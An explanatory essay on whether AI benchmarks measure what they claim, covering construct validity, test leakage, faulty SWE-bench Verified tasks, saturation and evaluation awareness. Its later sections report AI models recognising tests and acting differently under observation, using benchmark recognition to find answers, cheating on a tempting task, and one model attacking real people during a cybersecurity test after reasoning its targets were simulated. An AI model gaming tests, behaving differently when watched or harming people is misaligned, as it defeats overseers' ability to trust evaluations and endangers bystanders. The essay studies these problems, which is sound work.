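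Test questions can also be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it would solve the same kinds of problem with large, awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths questions, although leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that the results are evidence of general logical reasoning. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, Ananya reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point in 2024, writing that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. HellaSwag, for example, is a well-known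 benchmark of "common sense", but its task is to pick the most likely ending for a short scenario.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have had this problem for much longer. They use the word construct for a property, such as intelligence or openness to experience, that they cannot measure directly the way they can measure height. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures its intended construct. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea for psychological tests in 1955, and researchers now look for several kinds of evidence for it.

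A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable test of the ability, and content validity if it covers all the important parts. As a test of mathematical reasoning, GSM8K has good face validity but poor content validity, because it contains no proofs. Ecological validity depends on how closely the test resembles the situations in which people would use the ability. Predictive validity depends on whether scores forecast later performance. Criterion validity is broader and depends on whether scores match some outside result that people care about.

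Convergent and discriminant validity depend on comparisons between tests. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other (convergent validity), and the two should agree with each other more than either agrees with a history quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, the scores are not evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

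Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark designers provide evidence of any of these kinds. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

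They found that 78.2% of the papers defined the ability in question, but almost half of those definitions were of contested notions such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Still, checking whether a paper reports a statistical test takes little judgement, and 16% is very low.

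Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, explain the limits of any data they reuse, guard against leaked questions, report uncertainty, analyse the errors and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. Error analysis is especially useful for claims about cognition. For example, when Llama-3.1-8B got the month questions wrong, it had often added correctly.

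### Telling one ability from another

Designers can argue for face or content validity without running any models, but they need scores from many models to check whether tests of the same ability agree with each other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the 48 benchmarks with usable results ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same capability generally agreed, but reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. A high score on one of these reasoning benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to reasoning.

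Answer format also mattered. Some benchmarks use multiple choice, some require a short exact answer, and others have a language model grade free text. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

One of the clearest problems was with BBQ, a test of social bias. In an item of this kind, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This also matters in practice because companies often report no other bias test when they release a model.

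Model size could explain some of this overlap. If larger models are better at everything, their reasoning and knowledge scores will rise together even if the two abilities are separate, just as taller children know more words because they are older. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for this kind of general ability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to make such an adjustment. The starting point is a standard model from psychology,

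x = Lf + ε

where x is the list of a model's test scores and f is a shorter list of its abilities, which nobody can observe. L is a table of "loadings", which specify how much each ability contributes to each test, and ε is the error, which includes noise and the quirks of individual tests. With two abilities, the equation for one test might be

score = 0.7 × (first ability) + 0.4 × (second ability) + error

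where 0 stands for the average model. A model with abilities of 1 and 0.5 should then score 0.9, and if it actually scores 1.0 the error is 0.1. A program looks for the loadings that best fit the scores of all the models at once. Convergent validity then means that two maths tests both have high loadings on the same ability, and discriminant validity means that a history test has a low loading on it.

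Kearns makes two changes. The first is to let each ability depend on the number of weights in the model, n:

f = w log n + r

Here w is how quickly each ability improves with size, and r is whatever size does not explain. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 billion weights to 10 billion adds as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. The other change allows for the fact that accuracy cannot exceed 100% and that even a hopeless model gets some multiple-choice questions right:

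accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The guessing rate is c, and z is the weighted sum of abilities, rescaled for the difficulty of the test. With five answer options, c is 0.2, so accuracy is 60% when z is 0 and approaches 100% as z grows.

Kearns fitted these equations to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In the standard statistical model, a single ability that rose with model size accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. In the new one, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The third loaded most heavily on puzzles that involve tracking something over many steps, and was mostly present in the largest models.

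Kearns concludes that the single dominant ability was a stand-in for size, but the results don't quite support this. A version with the accuracy curve but no adjustment for size found almost the same three abilities, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to have split up the dominant factor. Kearns also hid each set of puzzles in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict how the top-scoring models would do on it. The average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for the best existing method, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The equations are a good way to study how many abilities a set of benchmarks measures, but the number is still uncertain.

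The answer can also depend on the choice of statistical test. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tasks with software tools, measure anything that academic tests do not. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the standard test for the number of abilities found only one. But when Zhu hid an economic benchmark and predicted its scores from the rest, three factors did slightly better than one with linear methods, which were the most accurate. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. The three factors also improved predictions for the academic benchmarks. So the scores probably contain more than one dimension, but the additional dimensions don't separate professional work from exams.

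### Luck and consistency

A model's score would change somewhat if its testers had picked different questions. Suppose it answers 90% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error, which is the typical gap between this score and the one it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

(This figure and those in the next three paragraphs are illustrative.) The usual 95% margin is twice that, so a rival model that scores 92% on a separate set of 500 questions is not clearly better.

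If both models answered the same questions, testers can compare them more precisely, question by question. The rival got ten more questions right. If it got 15 right that the first model missed, and missed 5 that the first model got right, the standard error of the two-point gap is 0.9 points and the lead is probably real. If those counts were 35 and 25, the standard error is 1.5 points and the lead could be luck. Both cases produce the same two percentages, so testers need the question-by-question results to distinguish them.

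The formula also makes no allowance for whole topics that the designers left out.

A single percentage also doesn't show whether a model is consistent. Suppose testers give every question five times to two models that are each right 97% of the time. One has an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, while the other always fails the same 3% of questions and always gets the rest right.

| | Right on one try | Right five times out of five | Right at least once in five |
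| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random slips | 97% | 86% (0.97⁵) | almost 100% |
| Fixed failures | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Two models can get the same score on an ordinary benchmark even though asking again usually fixes one model's errors and never fixes the other's.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to 18 recent models. The benchmark has 544 questions that typically take people about a minute, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four variants. The researchers ran each question six times, then calculated how likely a model was to be right on one try and how likely it was to get all four variants right four times each (16 right answers out of 16).

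The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. They probably fail mostly on the same questions each time, rather than slipping at random. A model with 97% accuracy and random slips would get all sixteen answers in a group right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it always failed the same 3% of questions, and these were scattered at random among the groups, it would get about 89% of the groups entirely right (0.97⁴), which is much closer to the actual results.

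GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% of the time on all four tries, so its results hardly vary. Its score drops to 92.4% on the strict measure mainly because missing one question fails the whole group of four. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which came last, is erratic. It was right 68.7% of the time on one try but only 52.6% of the time on all four. On average across the 18 models, questions that a model failed on all six runs accounted for about half of the shortfall.

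Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability, since almost every model solved almost every group at least once. This standard is generous, because a model meets it with one success in sixteen attempts, even if it fails three of the four variants every time. The better models, however, usually missed only one variant in a group and got the other three right on every run. Whether they have the ability depends on how one defines it. A model may be able to count objects in general but not keys that overlap on a ring. A designer who called the ability "counting" would describe that result differently from one who called it "picking out partly hidden objects".

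Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models, with misjudged positions and miscounted objects the most common. Part of this is simply because 58% of the questions include an image. But there is other evidence that vision is a separate weakness. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55% to 98%, while its score on vision tasks rose only from 67% to 70%. (Another language model sorted the errors by cause. A second one assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.)

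Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of mostly earlier models had failed it, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. They also count a refusal as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Counting refusals as failures is fair if the aim is to find out whether users get an answer, but a model's refusal to count mugs is not evidence that it can't count.

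Individual volunteers or staff who tried one variant from each group were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models, and nobody tested whether they would be right on every attempt. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on maths and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. This undermines a common way of interpreting test scores. An employer can safely assume that an applicant who can do difficult calculations can also count mugs, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong.

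### What an average hides

Even a precise and consistent average may be a poor guide to how a system will do in a particular case. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

The average also depends on whose faces are in the test. If a test set contained only those two groups, in equal numbers, the program would be right 82% of the time. With nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman, the same program would be right 96% of the time.

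When a benchmark combines many tasks, its overall score doesn't show which ability improved. BIG-bench, the source of BIG-Bench Hard, has more than 200 tasks, and in a simple average a task about sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning. A model could therefore rise in the ranking by learning more about sports, and someone who saw only the overall score might conclude that it had become better at reasoning.

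Average scores can also make a system look like a better version of a human expert when it is doing something different. Burnell and colleagues describe a program for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers who built it could not easily explain why it missed them.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately for each kind of case and publish the outcome for every item. They cite an analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported their results in full. With item-level results, outsiders could check for weaknesses the original researchers had not considered and compare two models question by question.

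But smaller groups give noisier results. A score of 90% on 20 items has a standard error of 6.7 points. Anyone who divides a benchmark into a hundred such groups will find some that look alarming by chance. Researchers can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which groups to compare and collecting enough items for each.

### Prediction without a definition

One reply is that a test can be useful even if nobody agrees on what it measures. Thermometers were useful long before physicists had settled what heat was. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks are valuable as stand-ins for performance in practice. Few people need a program that can sort photographs into ImageNet's particular categories, so the benchmark must be important for some other reason.

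According to the paper, a high score indicates wider ability only if the model hasn't trained on the test data and has learned the concepts the test was meant to capture. The second condition raises the problem of definition again, because researchers can't check whether a model has learned the intended concept without specifying that concept.

A stricter version of the reply would drop that condition and check whether the scores predict anything. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for four popular commonsense benchmarks. They tested 23 open models on these and on eight other tasks that should also need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request. They then used a formula to predict performance on the eight tasks for a family of models that had not been used to fit it. They checked whether including the commonsense scores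 made these predictions more accurate than using only the models' size and their scores on unrelated tests.

The benchmark scores most clearly helped predict performance on two tasks, one about characters with false beliefs and one about following physical events in a story. They helped with some other tasks only by certain measures, and hardly at all with sarcasm. Benchmarks of social common sense were not especially good at predicting performance on social tasks. Other researchers had improved the benchmarks by removing or rewording faulty questions, but the improved versions predicted performance no better than the originals.

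Some of the eight tasks were very small. One, on interpreting emotions, had only 31 items, so a score of 50% would have a standard error of 9 points, enough to hide a real relationship. Gevers and Daelemans's evidence that researchers need to check predictions for each task is stronger than their evidence that any particular prediction fails. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) describes a similar gap in education, healthcare and software engineering, where systems with high benchmark scores often prove less useful than expected.

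A company that wants software to summarise contracts can choose the model with the best score on a test that has predicted good summaries before, even if nobody knows why the test works. But without an explanation, the company can't tell when the test will stop working. Suppose maths scores have predicted skill at bookkeeping only because larger models were better at both. If a developer then trains a small model intensively on maths problems, it will have a high maths score but will probably be worse at bookkeeping than the score predicts.

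*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a position between prediction alone and a full theory of what is inside the model. A nomological network is a set of stated relationships between an ability, other abilities and test results, which researchers can check. On this view, a word such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the network, and researchers can use it without assuming that a corresponding thing exists in the model. A network for reasoning might predict that reasoning scores correlate strongly with planning scores and much less with scores on general knowledge. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that current benchmarks would not separate reasoning from knowledge in this way. Until better benchmarks do, a researcher who takes this view can report that a model does well on reasoning benchmarks, but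 has little basis for crediting it with reasoning as distinct from knowledge.

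## Leaked, faulty and outgrown tests, and models that recognise them

A benchmark can measure an ability well at publication and badly two years later. Its questions may have leaked into training data (contamination), or the best models may all score about the same (saturation). Some questions were faulty from the start, and these matter more as scores rise because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Models have also become good at recognising tests, and may behave differently during them than with real users.

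### How questions leak

Most benchmarks are on the web, where developers get much of their training text. People also discuss test questions in forums and paste them into code repositories. Some designers build their tests from public material, so the answers were online before the test existed. Developers can try to filter all this out, but they have to find it among trillions of tokens.

Suppose a model would get 60% of a benchmark's questions right unaided, but a fifth of them have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Its score is

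0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 68%

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% and 20% of the test questions leaked into its training data. If it answers every leaked question correctly, it scores 68% and ranks above a model with a true accuracy of 65% and no leaked questions. In general, a leak adds L × (1 − a) to the score, where L is the leaked share of questions and a is the true accuracy. That is 8 points here, but only 1 point for a model whose true accuracy is 95%. Leaks therefore raise the scores of weak models most, which makes the models on a leaderboard look more alike than they are.

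Nobody can work back from a score of 68% to a true accuracy of 60% without knowing how many questions leaked. If half of the questions had leaked, a model with a true accuracy of only 36% would also score 68%. If testers know which questions leaked, they can score the others separately, but the result is a fair estimate only if the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest.

The usual way to find leaks is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. This catches exact copies, but it would miss a problem that begins "A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls" if the training data had it as "Twelve trays came out of the baker's oven, with eight rolls on each". *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues deliberately put test data into GPT-2's training set. The word-matching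 method that Meta had used for Llama 2 was not good at finding it.

Only people with the training data can run such a search. Outsiders have to look for signs of a leak in the model's answers, for example by changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether accuracy drops. If they can see the model's probabilities, they can also check whether it assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. It should not do so if the test file was absent from its training data.

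### What one copy of a test does

Researchers can avoid the detection problem by adding the test questions to the training text themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, each with between 34 million and 344 million weights. The training text included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

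They measured how often each model got the right answer, and also its average penalty per token on the worked solutions. This is the same negative logarithm that training tries to reduce. For each number of copies, they fitted the curve

penalty = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are constants. The second term shrinks towards zero as C grows, so E is the floor that the penalty would approach with unlimited computing power. Without contamination, the floor was 3.594, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 2.7%. With a single copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models were already below that floor. With 316 copies, the floor itself fell to 0.0347, or a probability of about 97% per token.

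By this measure, one copy of the test helped more than any amount of extra computing power would. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a curve fitted to five small model sizes holds indefinitely. Accuracy, however, stayed near the uncontaminated level up to about 10 copies, then jumped to near its maximum at around 100. A model can assign a higher probability to a printed solution without being able to reproduce it from start to finish.

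The jump in accuracy came from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, no matter how many copies of the original problems the model had been trained on.

Memorised solutions are also fragile. Many programs pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy in models with little contamination, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated ones. One likely reason is that a model that has memorised a solution but can't solve the problem can't recover from a wrong token. If it has a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it will reproduce a 50-token solution about 61% of the time but a 400-token one only about 2%.

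The implications for the largest models are unclear. One copy of the MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens, which is about 0.02% of the training text of the largest model in the study but would be only about 0.00002% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3. Schaeffer and colleagues found that training on more fresh text diluted the effect of contamination, so a single copy may matter very little at that scale. But larger models also gained more from the same number of copies, and a popular benchmark is probably online in many places. The study provides better evidence that contaminated scores don't carry over to new problems than it does about how inflated any leading model's score is.

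### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Leaked questions usually raise scores, while faulty ones usually lower them. The best-documented case of both is OpenAI's coding test, SWE-bench Verified.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that the project's programmers have already fixed. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, and the changed code has to pass both. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

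Many of these tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests checked for something the descriptions did not mention. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task independently, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

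In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and failed solutions that worked. In one task, a diagram-drawing tool has to take account of Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the task description, so a working solution without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, one task description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three because the original programmers had fixed three at once. Another 5.1% had other problems.

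The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without such knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best model had already scored 80.9%.

But some models did pass tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

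OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and could have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the most striking cases for hints.

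This is convincing evidence that the models were trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The projects are also public, so a model may have learned about `edit_only` from Django's release notes without having been trained on the benchmark. An experienced Django programmer would know about it too, and that knowledge is useful to someone who wants help with Django. But it's a problem when people treat the score as evidence that a model can work out how to fix software that wasn't in its training data.

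On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same kind of questioning turned up fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems.

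Scoring programs can also be faulty. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used one gave MATH's reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They worked with its developers to correct the error, which had also lowered models' scores. Running the answer key through the scoring program is an easy check that would have revealed the fault immediately.

### When the best models all score the same

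OpenAI began its audit because scores had levelled off. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how common this is among 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score the test seems to allow. That score may be below 100%, because faulty items can make a perfect score impossible.

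They took the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. If the gap is tiny compared with the error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. If the gap is twice the error, the index is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 met this standard.

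That figure is probably too high, because of how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 86%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the gap and an index of 0.02, so the benchmark still separates the models. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. The 500 questions then count as about 22, the standard error rises to 9.7 points and the index to 0.84, so the same benchmark is rated highly saturated.

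They report that this choice has little effect on how the benchmarks rank by saturation. But when they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band on their five-band scale from very low to very high. Using the full number can only lower the index, so 29 out of 60 is best read as an upper estimate.

The index also measures only how close together the top scores are. Five models that all scored 30% would get a high value, even though most of the test was unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and accept that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

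They then tested several popular ideas about what makes a benchmark last. Benchmarks compiled by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and several, including BIG-Bench Hard, still separated the best models. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, and neither did asking for free text instead of multiple choice. A benchmark's age and a small number of questions predicted saturation most consistently.

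The result on private tests is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is enough to detect only a very large effect. It is also compatible with everything known about leaks. Keeping a test private stops models from memorising the answers, but they can still score highly by getting better at the task. The finding about experts is a little stronger, although crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and the effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of who wrote the test.

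As Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and every leading model gets nearly everything right, the models have probably mastered the task. The scores then can't show which model is better, but that may no longer matter.

A common reply to worries about saturation is that researchers can write harder tests. The Remote Labor Index supports this. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and the score is the share of projects on which judges consider the agent's work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a clear gap of about 20 points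 between leading models.

So the reply is correct, but each new test may not stay useful for long. The best score on the index rose by nearly 39 points in about thirteen months. At that rate it would approach 100% in about another twenty months, though the last projects may be the hardest. A very hard test is also uninformative at first. On a test with 200 projects, a score of 2.5% would mean five completed projects, and testers could not confidently rank that model above one that completed three. Freelance projects also mix many abilities, so the index has the same drawback as BIG-bench when used to support claims about a single ability.

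Researchers can also get more information from an old test by scoring it more strictly, for instance by requiring a model to answer correctly on repeated tries.

### Why it matters if a model suspects a test

Even a new, private and carefully checked test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably taking a test, which is called evaluation awareness. This problem is most serious for tests of how a model chooses to act, such as whether it will break a rule to finish a job. It matters less for tests of ability, such as counting, because a model that suspects a test still has to do the task correctly to pass.

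But awareness of being tested can also distort ability tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may deliberately do badly, or may cheat by using its knowledge that the task is a test. In one case Anthropic has described, a Claude model taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, recognised the benchmark and used that knowledge to find the answer.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 8% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations, the measured rate is

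0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 8% = 1.3%

If it has the same suspicion in only 10% of conversations with real users, the rate there is

0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 8% = 7.3%

The test would then understate the problem by a factor of more than five. But if the model broke the rule 1% of the time whether or not it suspected a test, the rates in testing and in ordinary use would be identical. Testers therefore need to know how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and how often the model is suspicious in tests and in ordinary use.

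The 96% in this example comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. According to the news report, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of the runs of one test. The figure counts runs in which the model considered the possibility, whether or not it believed it was being evaluated. A model that wondered about this in every conversation, including those with real users, would also score close to 100%.

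Anthropic's own measure is narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of automated safety tests, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

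Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's more frequent suspicions of being tested make its real-world behaviour harder to predict, Help Net Security reported in November 2026. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct a safety result for awareness without knowing which way it skews the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

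### Noticing a test and acting on it

Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked 12 models which were tests. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors.

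These scores are well above chance, and a model that suspected every conversation of being a test would have scored 0.5. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure how well models can tell tests from real conversations when asked, not how often they do so unprompted. A different mix of real conversations would also have produced different scores, because every model in a separate comparison judged real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 more natural than those with other models.

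Other researchers have looked inside models for a distinction between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to separate the two in six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This is limited evidence that the models recognise tests. Test questions tend to be tidier than real requests and often come with answer options, so a probe may be detecting the format even if the model doesn't represent anything like the idea of a test.

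A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test, saying so in written reasoning, and acting on it. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test misses any silent recognition and includes cases where the remark did not affect what the model did.

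The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the model misbehaved more often. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, so a model could be very good at spotting tests and still behave the same way in them as elsewhere.

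*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) may explain some of the disagreement. It compares six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent partway through a long task meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

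Hsu and Arnesen then told the models that they were in an evaluation, which made no significant difference. But when they told the models what the evaluation was for, performance rose or fell substantially depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often gave a wrong purpose in their reasoning also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. For example, a model whose reasoning says the aim is to finish the task no matter what might ignore a warning that it would have followed in ordinary work.

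A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating and added a line saying that the task was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. In the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%, which could easily be chance. The work covers only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also gives a strong clue about the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result may be another example of what Hsu and Arnesen found.

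Suspecting that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

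This last finding makes it hard to treat the behaviour as an honest mistake about whether the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that its actions have no real consequences. That seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do the same harm as one that disregards the consequences.

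One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, proposes taking real conversations that users had with an earlier model, removing identifying details, keeping the beginning of each one, and letting the new model continue from there. These conversations contain fewer of the signs that reveal an artificial test. Only a company with many users has enough of them, and they may not include the situations in which a more capable model would cause trouble. The method is also better suited to studying behaviour than ability, because most real conversations have no answer key.

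## Right answers reached the wrong way, and failures that hide an ability

A model may get the right answers on a test without using the ability being tested, or may have the ability and fail for some other reason. The best-known example of the first problem is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

### Clever Hans

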